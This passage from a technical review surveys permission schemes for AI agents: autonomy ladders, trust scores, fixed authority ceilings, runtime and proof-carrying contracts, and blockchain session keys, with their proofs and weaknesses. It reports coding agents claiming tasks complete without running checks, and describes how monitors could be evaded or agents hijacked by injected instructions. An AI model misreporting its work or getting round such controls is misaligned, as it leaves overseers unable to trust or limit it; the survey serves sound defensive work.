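Weber and Taneja give no values for N or for the limit on corrections. Read literally, their first condition would prevent the promotion of an agent that never needed a correction, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero.

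The system lowers the agent's level for a skill without human approval if the correction rate rises too far or the inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain the level, the agent must meet every condition again, including a new authorisation. Requiring authorisation for promotion but not for demotion is sensible, since a mistaken demotion usually only causes a delay.

A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that its reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem and recommend monitoring reviewers with periodic planted checks. Researchers have long documented such lapses among people who supervise automated systems.

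### The network-operations ladder

Malik (2026), who works on networking for Microsoft Azure, describes levels of autonomy for agents that diagnose and repair faults in a major cloud provider's network in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. At level 0, the agents suggest repairs and engineers carry them out. At level 1, the agents carry out repairs that an engineer has approved in advance. At level 2, they act first and an engineer reviews the result. At level 3, they handle approved categories of incident without an engineer. At level 4, they may also revise their own operating procedures.

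Promotion depends on five measures: the success rate, the time taken to resolve an incident, the share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, how often the system has to undo a repair, and how often people override the agents. Performance must meet a threshold on every measure for a minimum period. Malik does not publish the thresholds or the period. The paper describes promotion as automatic and does not name anyone who signs it off, although somebody presumably approves the categories for level 3.

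The system demotes agents using circuit breakers, which are rules that trip when failures exceed a limit. If agents fail too often in one category within a set time, their level for that category drops. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Repeated overrides by engineers trigger a review and possibly a demotion.

Requiring good results on all five measures makes an agent less likely to be promoted by luck. But the override rate has the same weakness as Weber and Taneja's correction rate, because it also falls when engineers stop checking.

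### SAFEFLOW's trust score

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate measures with one probability. It gives every agent and every piece of information a numbered level, with lower numbers for more trusted agents and more sensitive information. An agent cannot see information whose number is lower than its own. If the agent needs such information for a task, a verifier can promote the agent by lowering its number. The verifier is a language model, so no person has to approve the promotion.

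The trust score estimates the probability that the agent will handle sensitive information responsibly. Two counts, α and β, both start at 1, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each of the agent's latest 100 operations then adds a weight w to α if it was clean, or to β if it was a violation. The score is α / (α + β), and the agent qualifies for promotion when its score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.98.

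Suppose every operation has a weight of 1 and the agent commits no violations. After n clean operations, it qualifies if:

(1 + n) / (2 + n) > 0.98

1 + n > 1.96 + 0.98n

n > 48

An agent with no violations qualifies on its 49th operation, because 48 clean operations give a score of exactly 0.98 and the score must exceed that threshold. A busy agent could reach 49 operations in minutes. An agent with one violation needs 98 clean operations. An agent with two violations in its latest 100 operations cannot qualify, because its score is at most 99/102, or about 0.971.

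In the full scheme, each operation's weight is c·e^(−k·level), so operations on more sensitive information count for more. Li and colleagues leave c and k unset, though their values make a large difference. If there are n operations of equal weight w and no violations, the condition becomes nw > 48.

| Weight of each clean operation | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 97 |
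| 0.48 or less | Impossible within 100 operations |

A violation immediately demotes the agent to a level where it can no longer see the kind of information it mishandled. But the published formula does not reset the agent's score. If an agent commits a violation after 99 clean operations, its score is 100/102, or about 0.9804, which is still above the threshold. That score would qualify the agent for immediate promotion, so the demotion would last only if the verifier refused to promote it.

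An agent also keeps its operation record after a promotion. Li and colleagues require a longer history, such as 150 or 200 operations, before an agent can move up two levels at once, but two single promotions in quick succession would have the same effect and could rely on almost the same 100 operations.

### What a track record can show

A score of 0.98 is only a best estimate of the agent's true rate of clean operations. Under SAFEFLOW's starting assumption, the probability that the true rate is below 98% after 49 clean operations is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Bringing this below 5% would take 148 clean operations, but the standard window holds only 100.

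Small samples are also a problem when the record consists of human approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) compares nine unmodified approvals out of ten with ninety out of a hundred. Both rates are 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the smaller sample and from 83% to 94% for the larger one.

One proposed threshold allows an agent more autonomy once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Jarmak attributes this to a practitioner's article that reports no measurement to support it. Jarmak recommends first deciding how large an increase in failures would make the promotion unacceptable, then working out how many observations are needed to detect an increase of that size. For rare failures, that number can be too large to be practical. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 software releases go seriously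 wrong, a company would need about 3,000 successful releases in a row, which would take about four years at two releases a day.

Few agents would stay the same for that long. Jarmak points out that a record describes one model version with one set of instructions and its surrounding software, so the record may no longer apply if any of them changes. A record also covers only one class of action. Hundreds of clean service restarts do not show that an agent can safely replace the credentials that other programs rely on. SAFEFLOW, by contrast, combines an agent's operations across all its tasks into one score.

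A high approval rate can be misleading. A reviewer might approve every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting which customer's data it covers. The agent would then have a 100% approval rate, even though it would repeat the error unsupervised. Jarmak therefore counts modified approvals separately, keeps rejected and timed-out proposals in the total, and follows each action long enough to see whether somebody had to reverse it. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for irreversible actions that could do widespread damage, however good the agent's record.

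### Evidence that the agent produces itself

The main objection to earned authority is that the agent produces much of the evidence, and a longer record does not remove this problem. A coding agent may write the tests that its own code has to pass, and it decides when to report a task as complete. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, warn that relying on such evidence for security "gives the beneficiary partial control over its own privilege". The agent may gain privilege this way without intending to, by writing weak tests or following an injected instruction to write them.

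Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, but ran no test or other check between the edit and the claim of completion for 186 of them (57.8%). The unchecked work may have been correct, and one developer's sessions are not a representative sample. The study counted a check as proof whether or not the code passed it, so at most 42.2% of the items had passed a check. Khan and K S propose five autonomy levels with automatic demotion, and suggest that at least 95% of completed items should have proof before agents may build on one another's work unsupervised.

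The objection applies to the three detailed schemes to different degrees. In the Digital Apprentice, people make the corrections and authorise each promotion, and the agent cannot supply either by itself. In Malik's network, a separate agent checks the devices' health after each repair. This provides evidence about the network beyond the repairing agent's own report, though the checker belongs to the same system. The objection applies most strongly to SAFEFLOW, because its verifier is a model that reads the record of the agent's actions.

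A good record also does not show that an agent is safe from attack. Zhang and Zhang note that an agent's skill at its job is not evidence that it can resist prompt injection. An attacker who waits until after the promotion to hijack the agent can use all the privileges it has earned.

### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang accept the objection but keep earned authority. In their proposal, evidence determines how much authority is active, but the security guarantee does not depend on that evidence. When a user issues a grant, it fixes three things. The ceiling, B, is the set of effects the agent could ever cause under the grant. The initial active authority, P₀, is a subset of B. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change to the agent or its task after which the grant may remain valid.

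As the work goes on, the system proposes new levels of active authority. A reduction needs no evidence. An increase, or an exchange of one permission for another, must meet the evidence condition in the grant. A monitor outside the agent then calculates the active authority at time t as

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the proposed set and ∩ keeps only what is in both sets. No test result or track record can change B. Only the user can, by issuing a new grant.

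Suppose a user lets a coding agent read and edit a repository, and would let it earn the right to run tests and push its changes to one branch. The user does not want it to deploy anything. So B is {read, edit, test, push} and P₀ is {read, edit}.

| Event | Proposed authority | Active authority |
|---|---|---|
| The user issues the grant | Read, edit | Read, edit |
| Reviewers accept a series of edits | Read, edit, test | Read, edit, test |
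| The agent's changes pass their tests | Read, edit, test, push | Read, edit, test, push |
| A year passes without an error | Read, edit, test, push, deploy | Read, edit, test, push |
| The operator switches to another company's model, a change outside the envelope | Read, edit, test, push | None until the user intervenes |

In the fourth row, the intersection removes deployment regardless of how good the evidence is. In the last row, the proposal is within the ceiling, but the user approved a different agent. The monitor checks every change made since the user issued the grant. If any change is outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action. A protected action is one whose effects the monitor controls.

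Zhang and Zhang list six areas in which a change may matter: the agent's model, instructions and memory; its tools; its sub-agents; the phase of the task; outside material that becomes a lasting influence on the agent; and the enforcement system itself. For example, when a coding agent moves from the testing phase to pushing code, its actions have larger consequences even though its model and tools stay the same, so a system that checked only for new tools would miss the change.

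Some changes to the agent need not suspend the grant. The user could write an envelope that allows the agent to store new memories but not to change its model. Agents at level 4 of Malik's ladder can revise their own procedures, so their envelope would have to allow such revisions or require a new grant after each one.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent cannot extend its effects beyond what the user granted:

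Effects(π) ⊆ ⋃ Scope(L), taken over every ceiling L that the user issued during run π

Here Effects(π) is everything protected that happens during the run, and Scope(L) is the set of effects that ceiling L covers. With only one grant, the right-hand side is just B. The core of the proof is a chain for each action:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The first link holds if the monitor's description of the request covers everything the action does. The second holds because the monitor rejects any request outside the active authority, and the third follows from the intersection. The full version needs six assumptions and also covers sub-agents and a monitor that cannot observe every detail of the agent.

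| Assumption | What it requires | How the coding agent could exceed its ceiling otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted | It deploys by a route that the monitor does not cover |
| Sound view of the agent | The monitor's estimate of what the agent could do includes everything it really could do | It gains a network tool unnoticed, and a test run sends data outside the company |
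| Sound admission | The monitor admits an action only if it passes every required check | The monitor admits a deployment that failed the check |
| Attenuating delegation | A sub-agent gets no more authority than its parent has and its subtask needs, and the chain of sub-agents is finite | A sub-agent receives a deployment right that the main agent never had |
| Monitor integrity | The agent cannot alter the monitor, its stored grants or its log | It adds deployment to B |
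| Attribution to one grant | Each action must be valid in full under a single grant | It combines a right to edit the repository with a right to read the live system's settings, and so edits the live settings |

Of the theorem's six assumptions, the sound view is the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang prove that the theorem needs it by constructing a counterexample. The other five assumptions hold and the monitor applies its rules correctly, but its picture of the agent is outdated, and the number of forbidden effects grows without limit. No program can calculate exactly what an agent could do if the agent can run arbitrary software, so a real monitor must overestimate and will sometimes block harmless work.

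The theorem also doesn't cover harm from the flow of information between individual effects. An agent permitted to read a secret and to send a message may put the secret in the message. The theorem doesn't show that the agent did what the user wanted, either. Its protection depends on the choice of B, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing it. A user who includes deployment in B "just in case" gets no protection against a bad deployment.

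### The value of promotion below the ceiling

If an agent can produce all the evidence for its own promotions, the user should assume that an attacker who controls it can obtain everything in B. For security purposes, the user has granted all of B from the start. Promotion still limits the damage from ordinary mistakes and saves people from repeated approval requests. Weak signals such as test pass rates are acceptable for this purpose because they can raise the agent's authority only as far as B, which the user has already accepted.

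The guarantee can be stricter if some permission depends on evidence the agent cannot produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation. Suppose the coding agent needs a manager's signature before it may push. Until the manager signs, the guaranteed limit is {read, edit, test}, even if an attacker controls the agent. Zhang and Zhang find such limits with a kind of reachability analysis that covers everything the agent could earn from its initial authority. No program can do this calculation for every case, so B is the guarantee a user can rely on in practice.

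As with roles, a ladder guarantees only that the agent will not exceed the highest level it could reach by its own conduct. The Digital Apprentice requires a person's authorisation at each level, which gives a tighter guarantee if people check properly. SAFEFLOW's closest equivalent to a ceiling is its rule that the verifier must always rank above the agents.

Like roles, earned permissions can outlast the need for them. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that goes unused for a set number of steps. Parkinson and colleagues would instead show the agent's planning component the penalty attached to its current authority, so that it can choose options that need less privilege and release what it no longer needs. This relies on the agent's cooperation, which an agent under an attacker's control would not give. Automatic removal does not change the worst case either, because the agent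 could earn the permission back the same way.

### Evidence that no longer applies

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also keeps authority below a fixed ceiling and credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier structure. What Shajari adds is a test of whether old evidence still justifies present authority. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

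Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. An evaluation of version 17 of an agent's software can be genuine and up to date but not apply to version 18. This makes an enforceable rule of Jarmak's warning that a record belongs to one configuration.

Evidence can also stop applying even if the agent has not changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its evaluation in calm markets. If prices become much more volatile, the evaluation remains valid, but the conditions it covered no longer hold. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each order, or let the agent only make recommendations. The agent can regain its authority when suitable evidence applies again. Zhang and Zhang's monitor suspends the whole grant when a change is outside the envelope, whereas Shajari's system recalculates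 the agent's authority and can leave unaffected permissions in place.

A demotion must also apply to actions that the system has approved but not yet carried out. Shajari numbers each state of an agent's authority. Suppose the system approves an order under state 41. While the order waits in a queue, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which starts state 42. The enforcement point then rejects the order because its state number is out of date, and the agent has to request approval again.

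Shajari's system separates the sources of evidence from the component that sets the agent's authority, and does not allow the agent to rewrite the policy or the decisions about evidence. But it accepts evidence from any kind of source, including other AI models, and relies on whoever deploys it to ensure that those sources are independent and trustworthy. It therefore meets the objection about self-produced evidence only if the organisation's policy requires evidence that the agent cannot produce.

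### Which schemes have been tested

Only the network-operations ladder has run in production. For the others, the published tests cover different parts of the system or a simulation.

| Scheme | Who or what approves a promotion | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Malik | Automatic, with no named approver | In production on a cloud network |
| Shajari | The organisation's policy, applied to current evidence | Prototype with a simulated broker |
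| Weber and Taneja | A person | Small pilot that did not test promotion |
| Li and colleagues | A verifier model | Benchmarks for other parts of the system |
| Khan and K S | A set of evidence requirements | Levels are a design only |
| Zhang and Zhang | The evidence condition in the user's grant | Proofs only |

In Shajari's scripted trading tests, authority shrank and recovered as the evidence changed, and the prototype rejected out-of-date orders before they reached the simulated broker. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed in one setting.

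Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, and a language model judged the answers. The average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 after the system switched to another way of generating answers. The pilot tested whether the system could recover quality, but not whether its promotion rule picks out agents that deserve more authority.

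The SAFEFLOW benchmarks consist of 332 scenarios with deceptive screens and similar traps, and 25 in which several agents compete for shared resources. Each of the 332 scenarios is self-contained, so an agent cannot build up the long record that the trust score requires.

Malik reports that after several months the network agents resolved over 90% of well-understood types of incident without human help. They took unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers. More incidents moved from supervised to autonomous handling as the agents' procedures proved reliable. This is the best evidence that an organisation can operate such a ladder, but Malik does not compare it with giving the same agents fixed permissions. The system also limited how many devices one action could affect and automatically undid failed repairs, so the safety record may be due more to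 those safeguards than to the promotion rules.

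## Contracts that set what an agent may do

Malik's network limits how many devices one action can affect, and that limit applies to every agent, however good its record. An agent contract sets limits like this for a single task, and software outside the model enforces them. Of the several designs published in 2026, some mainly limit the resources an agent uses, while others limit the conditions under which it may act or the effects it may have.

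### What roles leave out

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that RBAC is too coarse for work that several agents share. A role can give an agent access to a dataset, but it cannot limit that access to when the agent is working for a particular user in a particular workflow. ABAC can express more, but it evaluates each request separately. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a staff list and a table of salaries by staff number. Each request is harmless on its own, but together they reveal what everyone earns.

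Some designs keep roles and add limits to them. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, each agent has a list of tools, and the system hides all other tools from the agent's language model. Quotas limit how often the agent can use each tool, and a person must review some steps before they proceed. However, these limits are set for each agent, so they stay the same from one task to the next.

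Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, define a role contract as a set of allowed actions and a set of obligations, such as citing sources. Other contracts can govern the order of steps. For example, a helpdesk agent might be allowed to email a customer only after a recent check that the customer has not opted out. Because the system records every step, it can find the first one that broke a contract. The paper sets out definitions and metrics but reports no test results.

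In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose that contracts also cover the end of a task. Besides blocking dangerous actions, their system would accept a task as complete only with evidence that software can check, such as a fresh run of the tests, and would not count the agent's own statement that it has finished.

### Limits on time and resources

A role that permits a call to an outside service puts no limit on the number of calls. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a team whose research agents fell into a loop, asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

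C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The table shows them filled in for an agent that reviews code. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | A repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O | Outputs and their minimum quality | A summary, a list of issues and a verdict, with at least 80% of issues correctly identified |
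| S | Skills, including tools | Read the repository, run tests |
| R | Resource limits | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of revision, $5 |
| T | Start time and duration | 30 minutes from the start |
| Φ | Conditions for success | The agent has reviewed every changed file |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | A budget or the time runs out, someone cancels, or an error makes it impossible to continue |

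The skill list S is the part of the contract most like a role. An agent with a contract for data analysis may not call a payment service, even if it is technically able to. Each resource has a separate budget, and using up any one budget ends the contract, so the review agent must stop after its 50 calls even if it has 90,000 tokens left.

When a main agent divides the work among sub-agents, a conservation rule applies to each resource:

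Σ cⱼ ≤ B

Here cⱼ is the amount agent j uses and B is the budget for the whole task. Before work starts, the main agent sets aside a reserve, typically 10–15%, and can divide the rest in proportion to the expected difficulty ωⱼ of each part:

bⱼ = (ωⱼ / Σ ωₖ) × (B − reserve)

Suppose a research task has a budget of 100,000 tokens, including a reserve of 10,000. The researcher's part has difficulty 3, the analyst's 2 and the reporter's 1, so the researcher gets 3/6 of the remaining 90,000 tokens, or 45,000.

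| Agent | Difficulty | Initial budget | Most it can use after the researcher finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 3 | 45,000 | Finished, having used 35,000 |
| Analyst | 2 | 30,000 | 50,000, if it takes the whole pool |
| Reporter | 1 | 15,000 | 15,000, if the analyst takes the pool |

The researcher's unused 10,000 tokens and the reserve form a shared pool of 20,000. Even if the analyst takes the whole pool, the total cannot exceed 35,000 + 50,000 + 15,000 = 100,000 tokens. If the analyst delegates to helpers, their budgets come out of the analyst's. A main agent can give the same permission to ten sub-agents without exceeding its authority, but it cannot give each of them its whole budget.

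The rule does not prevent overruns, because the software receives a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but cannot stop the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. If the analyst above had taken the whole pool and then overrun by the same 16,000, the team could have used 116,000 tokens. The total is sure to stay within B only if the reserve is larger than any possible overrun or the system caps the length of each call in advance.

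### What the Agent Contracts experiments found

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small models from 2025. In the largest, one agent wrote Python code while another tested it and asked for revisions. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without. Under the contract, they had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and they saw how much of the budget they had used. Without it, they had no token limit, up to six rounds and no budget information.

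Average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The success rate was 52.9% (37 of 70 problems) under the contract and 60.0% (42 of 70) without it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

The saving must have come from parts of the contract other than the token limit, such as the lower cap on rounds or the budget messages. Given the mean and variance that Ye and Tan report, no run under the contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, well below the 50,000 allowed. The design does not separate the effects of the other parts.

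In another experiment, three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. The budgets given to the agents never added up to more than the total, which shows that the allocation software worked. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower under the contract, mostly because one run without a contract failed badly. Excluding that run, the variance was 1.4 times lower. In a smaller test on 24 crisis messages, token use was 23% lower, with no significant difference in quality.

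The remaining experiment compared three contracts on 50 logic puzzles. The success rate rose from 70% under the "urgent" contract to 86% under the "balanced" one, which allowed more reasoning and time. The last column below is based on the assumption that every timed-out run counted as a failure.

| Contract | Time limit | Success | Timed out | Correct among runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
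| Urgent | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% | 35 of 37 |
| Economical | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% | 38 of 43 |
| Balanced | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% | 43 of 45 |

On that assumption, the 16-percentage-point gain from urgent to balanced equals the fall in timeouts. The agents were about equally accurate when they finished. A user can therefore trade speed for success by choosing a contract. Since every run had a contract, the result does not show that having one makes agents more successful.

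These experiments tested limits on resources and time, but not whether the skill list keeps an agent away from tools it should not use.

### Gates that no good score can override

An agent could place a dangerous medication order well within its budget. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract to decide whether an agent may take a consequential action, given the evidence at that moment. It has six parts:

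⟨B, K, Π, H, E, G⟩

Suppose an agent in a hospital prepares a medication order. The autonomy boundary B determines whether the agent may place the order alone, needs a review (as it does here), or may not place it at all. The eligibility rule K checks that the model version drafting the order is approved for this kind of work. One of the mandatory gates in G requires the patient's information to be up to date, and this gate fails because the medication list is old.

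The transition policy Π then directs the system to fetch a new list and try again. Once the list is current, Π sends the order to a person. H specifies who can approve it, here a clinician with the right credentials, and sets the maximum queue length and waiting time. If no such clinician can respond in time, the system must hold the order or stop, and it may never treat a lack of response as approval.

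E is the record of every step, with the versions of the data, rules and software involved. An approval applies only to those versions, so if the medication list changes after the clinician approves the order, the approval lapses. Even after a valid approval, the system checks the gates once more:

Permit = (Π selects "act") ∧ (every applicable gate returns 1)

An unknown result counts as a failure. Zabolotnii contrasts this with systems that add up weighted risk signals and block an action only when the total reaches a threshold. In one vendor's introductory example, the threshold is 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, so the system doesn't block it.

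Zabolotnii compared the score with the gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. With its published example settings, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed a review. After Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it gave the same answer as the gates in every case. He also proved that, when signals are yes-or-no and each can occur alone, the two rules always agree if and only if the score's threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. At that setting, any single warning blocks an action, so the score works as a set of gates. The experiment is therefore evidence against badly set scores, since a carefully set score can be as strict as the gates.

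### From an agreed constraint to a proved action

Somebody has to choose the gates in advance, and it can be hard to foresee every situation where an action would do harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) shifts this work to the agent. The parties agree on what must remain true, and the agent must prove that each action keeps it true.

Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each action goes through these steps:

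1. Before work starts, the parties write the constraints as a precise condition C on the state of the task, such as "committed spending is at most 2,000".
2. They also adopt a model D of each tool, which lists every state a call might produce, including partial results and failures.
3. The agent chooses a call and writes a proof that it will preserve C.
4. A program called the Airlock, which controls all the tools, works out for itself the exact statement that the agent has to prove.
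5. A small proof checker verifies the proof. If it is correct, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

For a call with input i, when the agent can see v, the core of the statement is

View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′), for every active state s and every state s′

In words, the call must satisfy the constraints C in every situation consistent with what the agent can see, whatever the tool does. The model must also allow at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise, a call the model does not cover would pass, because it would have no outcomes that could violate C.

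Suppose the agent has committed €900 to a hotel. A further booking of up to €1,100 keeps the total within the €2,000 limit, so a proof exists if the hotel has the required rating. A booking of €1,101 would exceed the limit, so no proof could succeed. In Ciliberto and colleagues' sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address in a malicious email. The Airlock rejects both calls without detecting the conflict of interest or the prompt injection, because it only checks the proofs.

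The state can change while the agent writes a proof, so each proof must also cover a set number of the Airlock's own control steps. A call expires if it arrives after that many steps. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency the €300 it has held since the start. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

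### When the proof implies safety in the world

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints always hold while the contract is active, whatever the agent does. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models include everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's control step activates the contract only in a compliant state and keeps the state compliant between calls, and that the Airlock runs as specified. The theorem is about the recorded state, and they need two further conditions to extend it to the world.

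The condition they call fidelity requires the record to remain a true description of the world throughout the task. If the record shows €2,000 but a hotel also charges a €60 tourist tax, fidelity fails and the family has spent too much, although every proof was correct. The other condition, adequacy, requires the constraints to be strong enough:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Here ρ(w, s) means that record s truly describes world w. The travel contract protects the passport but not the family's home address. If the family also wanted to keep the address private, the contract would not be adequate, because the agent could disclose the address without breaking it.

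The agent also needs to be isolated so that it can act only through the Airlock. If it had another route to the family's mailbox, it could change things that the tool models do not include. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a sandbox whose only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the model provider. None of the assumptions depends on the agent being honest or competent, so the parties can check the system once and use it with any agent.

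Some constraints still depend on judgement, such as whether a hotel is pleasant. For these, the parties agree on an "expert", which could be a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its rating as the truth. The proof then guarantees that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7, though the hotel may still be unpleasant.

### Effect contracts

Ciliberto and colleagues developed their system for one agent under one contract. Wei and Xiong propose a model for several agents that share a task, and it does not ask the agents for proofs. A user first issues a grant, which lists the effects C that the task may have. An effect contract κ(c) then lists every effect that a particular call c could have, including effects on third parties. The operator of the service, or an auditor it authorises, signs this list. An enforcement point allows the call only if

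κ(c) ⊆ C

and the other conditions of the grant hold, such as its deadline and any approvals it requires.

In Wei and Xiong's example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a quarterly expense summary and send it to a manager, Alice. The grant lets the agent read the receipts and disclose the summary to Alice. One receipt contains the words "also copy finance-bob". If the agent follows them, its email would disclose the summary to Bob, which the grant does not allow, so the enforcement point refuses it. This works only if the effect contract for the email service distinguishes between recipients. If the contract specifies only that a call sends email to somebody, the enforcement point must also refuse the message to Alice.

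Wei and Xiong prove five results, each under its own hypothesis.

| Result | Hypothesis | In the expense example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation only reduces authority | Each delegation narrows the grant, and an enforcement point verifies the credential | An agent that reviews the summary can read it but not send it |
| Data cannot widen authority | Grants, credentials and effect contracts arrive through a signed channel, and an enforcement point checks every call | Text in a receipt cannot add Bob to the grant |
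| Mediation is sound: every effect is within the grant | Effect contracts list every real effect, and every effect passes through an enforcement point | The summary reaches only Alice |
| Shared limits hold when agents act at the same time | The system checks and reserves the budget in one indivisible step, refuses requests if its ledger is unavailable, and recognises retries | Two agents cannot both book the one flight that the task allows |
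| Composition loses no restriction | Each translation between systems preserves the data's labels and the meaning of every restriction | "May send this summary to Alice" does not become "may send email" |

The delegation result is a strict form of attenuation, because a sub-agent's grant must also keep all its parent's obligations and conditions. In a chain of three agents, C₂ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀, so the last agent cannot have an effect that the user did not grant. As in Zhang and Zhang's theorem about fixed ceilings, the guarantee is only as tight as the original grant. If that grant lists both Alice and Bob as recipients, text in a receipt can still lead the agent to choose Bob.

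Attenuation alone does not protect a shared budget. Suppose a task has €500 and two sub-agents each try to make a €300 purchase at the same moment. If both check the balance before either pays, each sees €500 and together they spend €600. Under Wei and Xiong's rule, the ledger reserves the money as part of the check and maintains

reserved + committed ≤ B

After one agent reserves €300, only €200 is available to the other. If an agent retries a payment that timed out, it sends the same identifier, so the service does not charge twice.

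Reserving budget requires knowing the maximum cost in advance. An agent can check the price of a flight before buying it, but Ye and Tan's agents could not know how many tokens a call would use. The limit also applies to only one task. A user or an attacker who splits a job into three tasks, each with a €500 limit, can spend €1,500 unless the system keeps a total for each user.

The composition result depends on changes to existing standards. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, have no built-in fields for the labels and restrictions that the theorem requires. If a restriction is lost between systems, the receiving system permits more than the user intended.

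### Smart contracts and session keys

When an agent makes payments on a blockchain, a smart contract can enforce the agent's permissions. The network runs the check, so the agent cannot skip it. The check matters because a standard blockchain account gives full control to whoever holds its private key, and nobody can reverse a completed payment.

Smart contracts can use roles, but a simple role can be too coarse for an agent. A "trader" role might let an agent call an exchange's trading function without limiting how much it trades or for how long. An agent that followed an injected instruction could then empty the account through trades the role permits.

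Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes accounts that give an agent narrower authority, with limits on time, functions and value. One way to set such limits is a session key, a temporary key that the account accepts only within them. For a request at time t to use function f and spend amount a, the check might be

t ≤ expiry ∧ f ∈ allowed functions ∧ spent + a ≤ cap

For example, a key could last 24 hours, work only with one exchange's trading function, and spend up to $200. If the check works, an attacker who controls the agent can spend at most $200 with that key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping these hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, along with lists of approved recipients and a way to revoke the agent's authority in an emergency. Judgements about meaning need other controls, such as alerts for unusual behaviour and referral to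 a person.

Algithami also describes accounts that need signatures from several parties, which can give a separate policy service a veto. The service has no veto if it, the agent and the user each hold a share of the key and any two shares are enough, because the agent and the user can then sign without it.

These tools are still immature. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, evaluated six Ethereum standards for permissions and delegation, and found five still in draft and one under review. They also describe the security firm Quantstamp's audit of an account that used session keys. One flaw let a particular sequence of calls bypass the spending limits. Another gave every session key the same permissions, which defeated the purpose of separate keys. Xia and colleagues know of no tool that can formally verify how an account's permission modules behave in combination. Algithami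 warns that badly designed checks can leave an agent with nearly as much power as the private key would give it.

### When the description is wrong

All of these contracts depend on a description of what the agent's tools do and on an enforcement point that monitors the relevant actions. Suppose an email service starts copying every message to an outside analytics company without telling its customers. When an agent sends a confidential message to a permitted recipient, the analytics company also receives it.

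| Contract | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| Ye and Tan's | It goes out, because it uses no more resources than before |
| Zabolotnii's | It goes out unless a gate detects the copy |
| Ciliberto and colleagues' | It goes out with a valid proof, because the tool's model leaves out the copy |
| Wei and Xiong's | It goes out if the service still reports its old version number |
| A session key | It goes out, because email does not pass through the blockchain |

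The theorems still hold in this example, but the fidelity assumption is false in Ciliberto and colleagues' system, and in Wei and Xiong's the call has an effect that its contract does not list. Wei and Xiong reduce the risk by tying each effect contract to one version of a service. If the service reports a new version, the enforcement point refuses the call until someone signs a new contract. This does not help if the service conceals the change or an attacker steals the key used to sign contracts.

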